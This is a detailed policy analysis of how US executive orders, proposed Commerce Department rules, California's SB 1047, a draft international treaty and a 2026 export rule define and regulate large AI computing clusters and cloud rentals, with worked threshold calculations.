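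### The order's three conditions

The order left the final definition of a cluster to the Secretary of Commerce. In the meantime, it defined a cluster as a set of machines that were in a single data center, were connected by data center networking of over 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), and together had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second "for training AI".

The order does not define a data center. An official could treat a campus of four buildings with 20,000 H100 GPUs each as one data center with 80,000 GPUs or as four smaller ones. That choice would determine whether the owner had to report anything.

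The network had to connect the machines "transitively", so indirect links were enough. If server 1 was linked to server 2 and server 2 to server 3, all three belonged to the same set. The type of network did not matter. The 2006 export formula rated servers connected by InfiniBand or Ethernet individually, whereas the 2023 order could treat them as one cluster. The order required a speed of "over" 100 Gbit/s but did not specify whether this applied to each link or to each server. A server with two links of exactly 100 Gbit/s would meet the requirement only if their speeds were added together.

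The capacity condition uses the theoretical maximum, so it counts the hardware. Idle GPUs count in full, and splitting them into virtual machines changes nothing. But the order names no bit length and does not mention sparsity, the shortcut that doubles the H100's advertised speed. The number of H100s that reach the threshold therefore depends on which line of the datasheet the reader picks:

| H100 speed used | Trillion operations per second | GPUs needed for 10^20 |
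|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, with sparsity | 3,958 | 25,300 |
| 8-bit, dense | 1,979 | 50,500 |
| 16-bit, dense | 990 | 101,000 |

The words "for training AI" narrow the choice somewhat, because they suggest a number format that developers can train with, but both 8-bit and 16-bit numbers would still qualify. The export measure TPP avoids most of this ambiguity by multiplying speed by bit length.

The order also required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A cluster exactly at the capacity threshold would perform that many in about 12 days at its theoretical maximum. The example cluster's 2,000 GPUs perform about 4 × 10^18 operations per second with dense 8-bit numbers, which is 4 percent of the capacity threshold, and would need 292 days at full speed to reach 10^26 operations. A company that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations on this cluster would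 have had to report the model, even though the cluster's owner would not have had to report the cluster.

At the example cluster's 1.4 kilowatts per GPU, 50,500 H100s need about 71 megawatts. TeraWulf's 401-megawatt campus in Kentucky could power up to 5.7 times as many once it is complete, and newer chips would probably put it even further past the threshold. A single large lease can now exceed a threshold that was meant to cover only the biggest clusters in the country. The order allowed for such growth by requiring the Secretary to update the conditions regularly.

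### What the Commerce Department changed in 2024

In January 2024 the department sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning the most capable models. That September it proposed a permanent system of quarterly reports in the Federal Register (2024). The proposal kept the figure of 10^20 operations per second but changed the other conditions:

- It raised the network speed from over 100 Gbit/s to over 300 Gbit/s.
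- It dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data center.
- It excluded sparsity and counted a multiply-accumulate step as two operations.

The notice gives no reason for the first two changes, one of which narrows coverage while the other broadens it. A cluster with 200 Gbit/s links would have met the order's network condition but not the proposal's. Under the proposal, machines in several buildings could count together if a fast enough network joined them.

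The rule on sparsity rules out the lowest count, 25,300 H100s. But the proposal does not specify a bit length, so the threshold could still be either 50,500 or 101,000 H100s. An operator with 60,000 could reasonably calculate its capacity as either 5.9 × 10^19 or 1.19 × 10^20 operations per second, and would have to report it only if it used the higher figure.

The effect of dropping co-location is easiest to see in a larger version of the example cluster. Suppose the operator had thirty times as many GPUs at each site:

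| | GPUs | Operations per second (8-bit, dense) | Share of 10^20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | 36,000 | 7.1 × 10^19 | 71.2% |
| Site 2 | 24,000 | 4.7 × 10^19 | 47.5% |
| Both sites | 60,000 | 1.19 × 10^20 | 118.7% |

Under the order, the operator has two clusters and reports neither. The proposal would treat them as one cluster above the threshold if the private network between the sites is faster than 300 Gbit/s and counts as "data center networking". That phrase could mean any network that data centers use, or only the network inside a single data center. The narrower meaning would bring back much of the co-location requirement that the department had removed. The November 2026 rule on remote access to AI chips has its own test for linked data centers.

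Splitting a training run between sites would therefore have kept the hardware out of the order's cluster reports. The developer would still have had to report the model, because the 10^26 threshold applied to the total computation, wherever the machines were. Each duty made up for a weakness in the other, since model reports covered split runs and officials could check hardware reports more easily than a developer's account of what it had trained.

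The proposal also left unclear whether companies would have to report each cluster's location and total computing power, as the order required. A company would first notify the department by email and then answer its questions within 30 days. The questions had to cover a list of topics about models, such as their training, security and safety tests, plus a general category for national security concerns. The list did not mention a cluster's location or power, though the department could have asked for them.

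The department had not issued a final rule when the order ended. The proposal also relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information about industries important to national defense. Revoking the order removed the instruction to collect the reports, but a later government could use the same law to demand them again.

### Who possesses a rented cluster

The order's reporting duty applied to companies and others who "acquire, develop, or possess" a large cluster, but the order did not define these verbs. This makes no difference for an operator that buys its own GPUs, installs them and keeps them in its building, because all three verbs apply.

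It is hard to say whether a tenant possesses a computing cluster. Suppose one AI developer rents all 60,000 GPUs in a single hall for three years, with exclusive use, as in CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI. In ordinary property law, a tenant can possess a house that the landlord owns. The order also distinguishes possession from ownership, since developers must report under it on the "ownership and possession" of their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. By that reasoning, the developer possesses the cluster. But the operator's staff control the building and can disconnect any server, and the developer may never have seen the servers.

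The purpose of the reports is a reason to include the tenant. According to the proposal, the government needed to know which companies "have the computing hardware necessary" to develop advanced models, and a company that has rented a whole cluster can develop one. The law firm Locke Lord (2024) described the proposal as a set of duties for AI developers and cloud computing providers, a description that covers at least the operator. On the best reading, the operator had to report, and a tenant with exclusive use of a whole cluster probably did too. The case for including a tenant is much weaker if it rents virtual machines that the operator can move to other servers.

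If both reported, the same GPUs would appear twice, but officials could match them by the location in each report. Unreported capacity is a bigger problem. A developer could rent 20,000 H100s from each of three operators in three cities and have as many GPUs as the tenant of the 60,000-GPU hall. Nobody would have to report a cluster, because each of the three is below the threshold.

The proposal changed "possess" to "coming into possession", which describes an event. Under that wording, a company that already had its cluster when the rule took effect might have had nothing to report, although according to the explanation in the same notice, companies that had already developed large clusters would be covered. The proposal also limited the duty to "covered U.S. persons": US citizens and permanent residents, organizations formed under US law, including their foreign branches, and individuals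 in the United States. Customer B is headquartered in China, so it would not have had to report even a much larger rental unless it rented through a US subsidiary. The American operator would have had to report its own cluster regardless of who rented it.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have regulated developers of the largest AI models. It also placed separate duties on any person who "operates a computing cluster", and avoided the word "possess". Its definition of a cluster kept the order's 100 Gbit/s and 10^20 operations per second but left out co-location. The definition appears in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a copy of the bill in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, and in *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill.

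The order also differed from SB 1047 by counting the maximum speed "for training AI". The bill required that the cluster "can be used for training" AI, but it did not tie the speed to training. An operator might therefore have had to count its chips' highest speed in any number format, even one too imprecise for training.

An operator under SB 1047 would have had to check the identity and payment details of any customer renting enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill. It would also have had to assess whether the customer planned to train one, keep the records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's resources promptly. These duties make sense only for the company that provides the service, so the bill identified the holder more clearly than the federal order did. A developer running its own cluster would have had no customers to check. The bill's definition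 of a person covers only nongovernmental bodies, which leaves out government supercomputers.

### Objections to the reporting rule

The Commerce Department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models or clusters, and that the reports would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each if there were 15. SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, replied that quarterly reports would take much longer. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024) pointed out that companies would need to involve legal and technical teams as well as the staff who forecast customers' demand for computing power. Forecasts would matter because the proposal covered clusters that a company planned to acquire within six months.

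The Chamber wanted annual reports. CCIA, another technology trade group, asked in *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) for reports once or twice a year and for 60 days instead of 30 to answer questions. CCIA and SIIA also considered email too insecure for such sensitive information.

All three groups asked whether a company had to keep reporting a cluster it had already reported. The notice partly answers this. According to its explanation, companies with no changes can send "a simple notification to that effect", but the proposed regulation, which would be the binding text, allows a short form only for companies with no reportable activity at all.

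Their complaint about the workload is more convincing for models than for clusters. Describing safety tests takes many people's time, while an operator of 60,000 GPUs already knows how many it has and where they are. None of the three groups objected to the threshold of 10^20 or to the network speed. CCIA and SIIA asked for consistent ways of measuring computing power, and both recommended principles from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. SIIA describes these as a method for calculating how much computation goes into a model. An operator using only that method would still not know which bit length to use for its cluster's maximum speed.

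The department argues for frequent reports in its notice. It says military suppliers will depend on advanced models, so the government needs to know who can build them and whether to support their development. It also says a quarterly schedule would provide timely information and let companies plan their work. These reasons support collecting the data but do not show why a cluster that takes many months to build needs a new report every three months.

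### A draft treaty with a limit of 16 GPUs

A reporting duty assumes that the government only needs to know about the largest clusters. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) starts from the view that no country can safely let anyone build AI far more capable than people. The draft treaty, written for MIRI, would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations and monitors those above 10^22. No government has adopted it, and the paper describes its thresholds as best guesses.

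The draft calls a regulated cluster a "covered chip cluster". A set of chips qualifies if its computing capacity or its memory exceeds that of 16 H100s. The draft fixes an H100's speed at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and its TPP at 15,824, so 16 of them have a TPP of 253,184. Their memory totals 1,280 gigabytes. The memory limit matters for chips that are slow but have a lot of memory. For chips with a third of the H100's speed and the same 80 gigabytes, the speed limit alone would allow 48, but the memory limit allows only 16.

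Separate chips count as one networked cluster if they meet any of these conditions:

- They are in the same physical location.
- The connections between their servers add up to more than 25 Gbit/s.
- They are networked to perform work together.

The order required a cluster to meet both the co-location and network speed conditions, while the draft treaty requires only one of them. The draft gives three eight-GPU servers in the same building as an example of a covered chip cluster. Apparently they would be one even if no cable connected them or three different companies owned them. Two such servers have exactly 16 GPUs and stay within the limit.

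The draft also removes the doubt about how to measure network speed by specifying the total bandwidth between all the servers. Five servers joined by four 10 Gbit/s links have a total of 40 Gbit/s and meet the condition, although no single link exceeds 25 Gbit/s. Chips in different cities that train a model together over ordinary internet connections would also count, because they are networked to perform work together.

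| | Same site | Network speed | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 order | Required | Over 100 Gbit/s, required | 10^20 operations per second |
| 2024 proposal | Not required | Over 300 Gbit/s, required | Over 10^20, without sparsity |
| SB 1047 | Not required | Over 100 Gbit/s, required | At least 10^20 |
| Draft treaty | Enough to join the chips | Over 25 Gbit/s in total, enough to join the chips | Over 16 H100s in speed or memory |

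The draft's wording covers "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" above the limit. Read literally, that includes any 17 H100s in the world, even if they are unconnected. Elsewhere, however, the draft lets smaller groups remain unmonitored as long as nobody brings them together or networks them to exceed the limit. That condition would be pointless if unconnected chips already counted, so the wording is evidently meant to cover only chips with one of the three connections.

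The example cluster has 125 times the treaty's limit on GPUs. Site 1 has 75 times the limit and Site 2 has 50 times, so the treaty would cover both sites even without the private network joining them. Even the 96 on-demand GPUs at Site 1 are six times the limit. With dense 8-bit numbers, the order's threshold is 50,500 H100s, about 3,200 times the treaty's. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. At the same price per GPU, 50,500 would cost about $1.6 billion.

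### Why 16

The limit on hardware follows from the limits on training. With 8-bit numbers, and assuming that the chips achieve half their theoretical speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second:

16 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 1.58 × 10^16

At that rate they take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 operations, where monitoring begins, and two years to reach 10^24, where the ban begins. Someone with an unmonitored cluster could secretly do a small training run, but a prohibited one would be impractically slow.

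The authors also wanted the limit not to affect ordinary people. Few individuals own more than 16 H100s, nobody would exceed the limit by accident with a few old game consoles, and 25 Gbit/s is faster than internet connections outside data centers. A lower limit would also be harder to enforce. The authors expect governments to find data centers with 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about those with 1,000, and think groups below 100 may be quite difficult to find. They concede that enforcing a limit of 16 would be challenging, but suggest that it might have to fall to eight.

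This limit looks extremely strict beside the US order's threshold of 10^26 operations, which 16 H100s would need about 200 years to perform. A limit of 64 would exempt more universities and small companies, and 64 H100s would still need 50 years to reach that threshold. But they could reach the treaty's own training ban at 10^24 operations in six months, so anyone who wants the higher hardware limit also has to argue for a higher training limit. The authors chose 10^24 because they think nobody can predict how much computation would produce a dangerous model, and because better methods produce more capable models from the same computation every year.

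The same problem affects the limit of 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep the same control over what people can build, the limit would have to fall just as fast, to about five H100s after one year and fewer than two after two. It would eventually cover consumer computers. Scher and colleagues therefore propose restricting research into better training methods, since a limit on cluster size cannot stay effective for long without such restrictions.

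### From a quarterly email to permanent inspectors

The 2024 proposal would have required a company with a reportable cluster to send an email every quarter and answer questions. The draft treaty would give each country 120 days to find every covered cluster on its territory and place it in a facility declared to an international technical body. A register would list the location, type and number of chips, their connections and, where available, their serial numbers. Countries would update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would normally require 14 days' notice and approval, and a broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

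These duties fall on the state, so the treaty does not have to settle whether the owner, operator or tenant possesses a cluster. A government would have to account for the example cluster's 2,000 GPUs at their two sites, regardless of who rented them. The operator could keep its data centers and property. The owner of a smaller group of chips might have to move them into a larger facility and use them remotely, much as cloud customers already do.

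Inspectors would then check what the chips compute. They could use cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, require operators to declare their workloads, and rerun some of them to see whether the results match. They could also slow the connections between chips, because with 2025 methods, training a model needs much faster connections than running one. If the technical body could not establish that a cluster was complying, the operator would have to switch it off. These inspections would reveal far more about customers' work than CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI lets CoreWeave see. The draft would give foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites, such as military or intelligence data centers, but the paper proposing it acknowledges that other countries might consider such exceptions unfair.

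Monitoring chips remotely through security features in the hardware would be less intrusive than inspecting them on site. Scher and colleagues do not trust the security features of current chips because owners could probably bypass them. They consider two to five more years the most relevant estimate for developing better ones, and want inspectors on site until those are ready.

### Objections to the treaty

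Some proposals would track only newly made chips, because these will soon outnumber the old ones. One objection is that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. The objection is right if the aim is to prevent any secret training run, because a hidden stock of 10,000 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in just over a day at half speed, however many monitored chips existed elsewhere. A government that only wanted to know roughly how much computing power each country had could more easily ignore the old stock.

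Governments could also abuse a system that centralizes chips, inspects training runs and tracks researchers. The authors accept this risk but think that superintelligence in the hands of a few people would be a greater threat to freedom. That comparison persuades only those who expect superintelligence soon and think a treaty could prevent it. Anyone else would see a definite harm in the monitoring and only a speculative benefit. The authors also acknowledge costs to industry and financial markets, the loss of useful AI and the risk that inspections leak secrets.

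Critics could also argue that the draft is too lenient because it lets the chips survive. A country that left the treaty could start training at once, whereas without chips it might need a decade or more to build the necessary industry. The draft uses monitoring so that people can keep using existing AI. It relies on other countries to respond quickly enough, first with sanctions and then with stronger measures if those fail.

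Training across many small groups is harder to police. Someone could hide 160 H100s in ten places, with 16 in each. No single group would exceed the limit, but together they could reach 10^24 operations in 73 days if they lost no speed to the slow connections between them. The draft forbids this. It treats the ten groups as one covered cluster as soon as they are networked to work together, bars countries from splitting up clusters to avoid the rules, and restricts research into training methods that would work outside monitored facilities. But an inspector who visited one of the ten places would find only 16 GPUs, which the treaty allows. To prove a violation, the inspector would need sales records that connect the places, a witness, or evidence of the traffic between them.

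## The proposed US rule on identifying cloud customers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that depends on who rents chips, unlike the 2023 order and the draft treaty, which depend on counting them. The rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024), would require American companies that rent out computing to check the identity of their foreign customers, however much those customers rent. The companies would also have to extend these checks to foreign resellers and report when foreign customers train certain large AI models.

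The proposal would carry out two executive orders. Order 13984, which President Trump signed in January 2021, called for identity checks on foreign customers because foreign hackers were renting American servers for attacks and moving to new ones before investigators could trace them. Order 14110, the 2023 AI order, added the duties on resellers and AI training.

The comment period closed on April 29, 2024. The department does not appear to have issued a final rule or formally withdrawn the proposal since then. In January 2025, Trump revoked Order 14110, which had instructed the department to propose the reseller and training provisions. The revocation left Order 13984 in place, and the department could still adopt the identity checks under it.

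### One definition for shared and dedicated machines

The proposal covers infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which it defines as a product that provides "processing, storage, networks, or other fundamental computing resources" and lets the customer run software "that is not predefined", including operating systems. The definition includes free trials and "managed" services, in which the provider looks after part of the system.

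The definition explicitly includes both logical allocation, in which "virtualized" services split one machine's resources between several virtual computers, and physical allocation, in which "dedicated" services give "the total computing resources of a physical machine" to a single person.

Like the Commerce Department's proposal, the "physical or logical" clause on Law Insider covers both physical and logical allocation, but it doesn't make clear how much capacity the customer gets. The proposal avoids that problem because its identity checks apply to accounts, regardless of the amount of capacity. It defines an account as "a formal business relationship established to provide IaaS products" with recorded transactions. If a provider moves a foreign customer from a virtual machine to a whole server, the account stays the same, and so do the provider's duties.

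However, the workload depends on the number of customers, not on how much computing they rent. The operator of the example cluster can split its 496 on-demand GPUs into 3,472 parts. If a different foreign customer rented each part, identifying them all would take about 1,160 hours at the department's estimate of 20 minutes each. Identifying Customer B, which rents 904 GPUs, would take 20 minutes. A provider could check riskier customers more thoroughly, but would have to collect the same minimum information from every foreign customer.

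The proposed rule is less clear about which services count as IaaS. Someone who only uses a chatbot cannot run their own software on the provider's machines, so the law firm in the earlier example would not be an IaaS customer. But the department says the definition covers content delivery networks, which keep copies of web pages close to readers, and services that translate web addresses into numerical ones. Many customers of those services cannot run their own software either. The department's explanation is broader than the definition, because it includes any service that gives customers access to hardware they do not control.

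The duties would apply to any "U.S. person" that offers IaaS. As in the department's later proposal on clusters, this term includes the foreign branches of American companies. It does not cover a provider's foreign subsidiaries, because the department accepted the argument that Order 13984 did not extend to them. A Singapore branch of the operator would have to identify its foreign customers, but a Singapore subsidiary that rented out its own GPUs would not, even if both had identical machines in the same building.

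### Identifying foreign customers

Each provider would write a Customer Identification Program. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider would have to collect the customer's name, address, means of payment, email address and telephone number, and find out where the customer will use the service. It would also record the IP addresses (the numbers that identify internet connections) from which the customer uses or manages the account, with dates and times.

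The provider would also have to check a customer's "beneficial owners", the individuals who own at least 25 percent of the customer or exercise substantial control over it. The provider could use documents or other methods, as long as it could form a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is. Its program would have to specify when it will refuse, restrict or close an account if it cannot verify the customer. The provider would have to keep the records for at least two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it.

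An account is exempt if the customer and all its beneficial owners are U.S. persons. To establish this, a provider has to ask American customers for some information too, but the notice is inconsistent about how much. The department's explanation applies the minimum list to all prospective customers, whereas the regulation's text requires it only for foreign ones.

Providers would certify their programs to the department every year. The certification would include the number of customers, a list of foreign resellers and details of foreign accounts that the provider could not verify. Providers would keep the names of verified customers in their own files until investigators requested them. The certification would not include the number of servers or chips, so the department could not use it to calculate how much computing foreign customers rent.

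The Secretary of Commerce could exempt a provider from the identity checks if it had an adequate program to deter abuse, but the provider would still have to report AI training. The Secretary could also ban or restrict accounts for foreign persons who repeatedly use American IaaS for cyberattacks, or for people in countries where many do so. A provider that broke the rules could face a civil penalty of $250,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Willful violations could lead to criminal penalties.

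### Extending the checks to resellers

A foreign customer can avoid an American provider's checks by renting from a company that rents from the provider. The proposal would therefore prohibit providers from dealing with foreign resellers that do not run their own identification programs. The provider would certify these programs each year and give the department a copy of any program within ten days of a request. If the provider learned that a reseller was not following its program, it would have to take steps to close the reseller's account, and to end the relationship within 30 days if it knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem.

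American resellers would count as providers and have the same duties as the company they rent from. They could agree with that company to adopt its program instead of writing their own.

The provider would thus be responsible for checks that the reseller carries out. It would see the reseller's written procedures, but the proposal does not require the reseller to give it a list of customers.

### Reporting AI training

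A provider would have to report any transaction with a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a large AI model capable of aiding cyberattacks. It would have to file the report within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about it. A foreign reseller would report to its provider, which would pass the report on to the Commerce Department.

The proposal does not specify how large such a model must be. The department planned to publish the technical conditions separately and update them as technology changed. The law firm Morrison Foerster warned in *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* that the definition could cover every sufficiently large model. The definition includes the ability to write persuasive messages or find software flaws if it could aid an attack, and most large general-purpose models can do one or the other. The size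 threshold would therefore largely determine which training runs providers had to report.

The notice gives four examples of transactions that providers would have to report. In one, an American company invests in a foreign company and pays partly in computing credits. The investor would have to report the deal if it has reason to believe that the foreign company will use the credits to train such a model, even though it may not yet have allocated any GPUs, physically or logically.

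In another example, an American company trains a model for a foreign customer on machines in a third company's building. The company doing the training has to report it, so owning the building does not by itself create the duty to report. This example is hard to reconcile with the definition of IaaS, because the customer is buying a trained model rather than renting machines to run its own software on.

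The report would identify the customer and give the dates of the training run, the estimated number of operations and the security measures protecting the model. One item is garbled but seems to refer to the type of AI chip. The list does not include the number of chips, although the department could ask for it in a follow-up request.

### What a provider can observe

A cloud provider already knows a good deal about its direct customers. It has their account details and payments, and its own systems record which machines it has allocated to them and for how many hours. These records set an upper limit on the amount of computation. Customer B's 904 GPUs can perform at most 1.8 × 10^18 dense 8-bit operations per second:

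904 × 1.979 × 10^15 = 1.79 × 10^18

At that rate, the GPUs would need about 21 months to reach 10^26 operations, the level at which Order 14110 required developers to report a model. If the department had chosen the same threshold for cloud customers, the operator could tell from its billing records that B had not reached it in a one-year rental. B could reach the European Union's threshold of 10^25 in 65 days, so the operator would need to know what the GPUs were doing to tell whether B had reached it.

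Billing records do not show this. Hundreds of GPUs that run at full load for weeks and constantly exchange data may well be training a model, but they could also be running a scientific simulation. The provider can measure power use and network traffic, which narrow the possibilities. But features such as the H100's confidential computing hide the work itself, and a contract may restrict what the provider can examine, as CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI does. A provider also cannot see what a customer rents from its competitors. If B trained one model partly on the operator's GPUs and partly on another company's, neither provider's records would show the total.

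The duty to report would depend on the provider's "knowledge", which includes being aware that something is highly probable. A provider could not escape the duty by deliberately ignoring the evidence. It would also have to tell the department which tools it uses to detect large training runs, but the proposal does not specify which tools would be adequate. In practice, the provider would have to ask the customer for much of the information in the report, such as how the customer protects the finished model.

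### Cost, privacy and evidence

In 2021, the department had asked for views on identity checks and received 21 comments. Many commenters expected substantial costs, and some thought the checks would fail because skilled attackers know how to avoid them. Others warned that restrictions on foreign accounts would drive customers to providers in other countries.

In response to concerns about cost, the department let providers adapt their programs to their size and risks. It estimated the total annual cost at between $270,672 and $171.7 million. The range is so wide partly because the department did not know how many companies resell cloud services. It assumed 25 providers and no American resellers for the lower figure, and added all 1,812 US telecommunications resellers for the upper one, although it thought most of them did not sell IaaS.

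Some commenters wanted the rule to be consistent with European and Californian privacy law. The department replied that those laws either did not protect the information or had exemptions that covered it. It did not require national identification numbers, which it considered unduly burdensome and unnecessary, and it allowed only employees who need the records to access them. These limits reduce the risk of leaks, but providers would still have to keep a dated record of the internet connections that each foreign customer uses. The department also asked whether providers should have to delete data about accounts that only Americans use, but the proposal does not require this.

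The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, questioned the need for the rule in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024). It argued that the government had published little evidence about how attackers use American cloud services or why the proposal would stop them. It added that the rule could make the government appear to be interfering with foreign users.

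The department's own analysis partly supports the complaint about evidence. The department could not determine how many attacks used American IaaS, and it lacked the data to compare the rule's benefits with its costs. It argued instead that attackers can replace rented servers quickly and that some resellers keep no record of who their customers are. This is a good reason to want better records from resellers but a weaker one to check every foreign customer, because an attacker with a convincing false identity could still pass.

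### The Cloud Security Act

In June 2026 two members of Congress proposed a more limited measure, a bill that would let cloud providers voluntarily tell the Commerce Department when they suspect a customer linked to a US adversary of misusing their services. Current law generally prohibits cloud companies from disclosing customers' content or records to the government, according to the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), so a provider that reports such a suspicion takes a legal risk.

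Accounts of the bill differ on whether it would also require identity checks. John Moolenaar, the Republican cosponsor, said it would require cloud companies to verify their users. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026) also reported that it would impose know-your-customer rules. The official record supports the voluntary reading. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Cloud Security Act* (2026) gives the bill's purpose as "to provide for exceptions for notifications" about certain foreign entities. The bill would amend the section of federal law that lists when providers may disclose customer information.

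Gottheimer, a Democrat, introduced the bill on June 30, 2026, and the House referred it to its Judiciary Committee. The official record from early July shows no further action.

A voluntary system would cost less than the 2024 proposal and would not affect customers nobody suspects. But providers earn money from the customers they would be reporting, and a provider that has never checked who its customers are has little basis for suspicion. The two measures could work together, with identity checks giving providers the information and the bill giving them permission to share it. Since the bill was introduced, the November 2026 rule on remote access has added licence requirements for some rentals of AI chips.

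### Customer B and a reseller

If the proposal were in force, the American operator would have to identify Customer B before opening its account. The fact that B rents 904 GPUs, at two sites and as virtual machines, would not affect that duty.

B could also rent through a US subsidiary. The subsidiary is a U.S. person, so the operator would have to look at its beneficial owners, who by definition are individuals. If no individual owned 25 percent of B, the result would depend on who had "substantial control" of the subsidiary, a phrase the department requested comments on. A Chinese manager who ran the subsidiary from an office in California would count as a U.S. person, because the definition includes anyone located in the United States. The operator would still have to identify any executive in China who had substantial control.

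Suppose a reseller in Singapore rents the 904 GPUs from the operator and sublets them to B. The operator's records show a Singaporean customer, its payments and 904 allocated GPUs. They may also show connections from China, unless B routes its traffic through another country. The reseller would have to identify B and keep the required records. The operator would normally learn B's name only if the reseller reported a large training run.

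| How B rents the GPUs | Who has to identify B |
|---|---|
| Directly from the operator | The operator |
| Through a US reseller | The reseller, as a provider itself |
| Through a foreign reseller | The reseller, under a program that the operator must ensure it has |
| Through two foreign resellers in a row | Unclear |

With two foreign resellers, the first would have to identify the second. The notice is inconsistent on whether the second would have to identify B. The department's explanation defines a foreign reseller as one with an account "with a U.S. IaaS provider", which the second reseller does not have. The regulation's definition omits those words and could include the second reseller. If it does, the operator would be responsible for the identification program of a company with which it has no contract and whose name it might not know.

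## The November 2026 US rule on remote access to AI chips

The 2024 proposal would have made cloud companies identify their foreign customers, but would not have limited how much those customers could rent. A rule in force since November 19, 2026 comes closer to a limit. Suppliers need a US licence to send advanced AI chips to a data center abroad if they know the data center will give companies headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, remote access to more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the equivalent of about 758 H100s.

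The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets a threshold for the share of a data center's hardware that covered customers have. The Bureau's explanation is compatible with several ways of calculating that share, and the same data center can be above the threshold under one method and below it under another.

### Renting before the rule

US export controls traditionally apply to goods, software and technical knowledge that leave the country or change hands abroad. In January 2009 the Bureau concluded in an advisory opinion that they did not apply to computing capacity provided through a grid or cloud, and reaffirmed this in 2014. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's summary of the new rule, adds that the Bureau did not consider it an export when a foreign customer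 used software on an American server, as long as the customer could not download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

The difference between buying and renting grew in November 2023, when the Bureau began to require a licence to ship advanced chips to any company headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there, even if the chips went to another country. *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that the Bureau confirmed this in guidance of May 31, 2026. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia therefore could not receive 1,000 H100s without a licence, but it could rent 1,000 from a Malaysian operator. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reports that the guidance also allowed genuine data center operators to keep using the chips they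 had until further notice.

Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, is suspected of selling such access to Chinese customers, according to *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026).

### The AI Diffusion Rule and the Remote Access Security Act

The Biden administration tried to control where computing power went by limiting hardware shipments worldwide. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, tightened the controls on chips and added a control on the weights of certain advanced AI models. It would have required a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere, with exceptions that depended on the country, the buyer and the amount.

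Several of the exceptions used TPP to measure the amount. One covered 18 destinations, including Japan, Germany and the United States. For certain transactions, the company receiving the chips had to certify that it would not transfer them outside this group. This included giving access through infrastructure as a service, according to a summary on JD Supra, a website for law firms' articles, so at least for this exception, the rule treated renting out a chip as a way of transferring it. If a shipment exceeded a cumulative 253,000,000 TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, the Bureau had to receive the certificate before the export.

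Another exception let limited amounts of computing power go to any country not under a US arms embargo. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* also describes two kinds of approval for data center operators, neither of which covered embargoed countries. Companies from the United States and certain allied countries could get a single approval to build around the world, while others could get approval for specified locations.

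In certain cases, cloud providers were also supposed to ask whether a customer intended to export an AI model and to apply for a licence if the export required one, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). Companies had 120 days from publication to comply with most of the rule. That period ended in May 2025, the same month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally removes most of the earlier rule, including the control on model weights.

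Congress considered a more direct approach, the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to the remote use of controlled technology. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, a result also given in Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The bill does not appear to have become law.

The Bureau had meanwhile begun to ask about remote users when it licensed chips for China itself. A rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 requires applicants to list remote users who are located in China, Macau or six other countries, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in one of them. The company receiving the chips must also screen its customers to prevent unauthorized remote access.

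### What the new rule requires a licence for

The new section of the export regulations, 15 C.F.R. 744.24, requires a licence to export advanced chips, reexport them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a foreign country if two conditions are met. The first is that the person doing so knows that a data center will use the chips. The second is that the data center will provide a significant volume of computing power, directly or indirectly, "to or for" an entity with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of countries under an arms embargo.

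The rule still regulates the supply of hardware, and rental matters because it is the purpose of that hardware. Wiley therefore concludes that the rule considerably narrows the Bureau's earlier position without entirely overturning it. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, simplifies this by describing the rule as treating remote access as an export.

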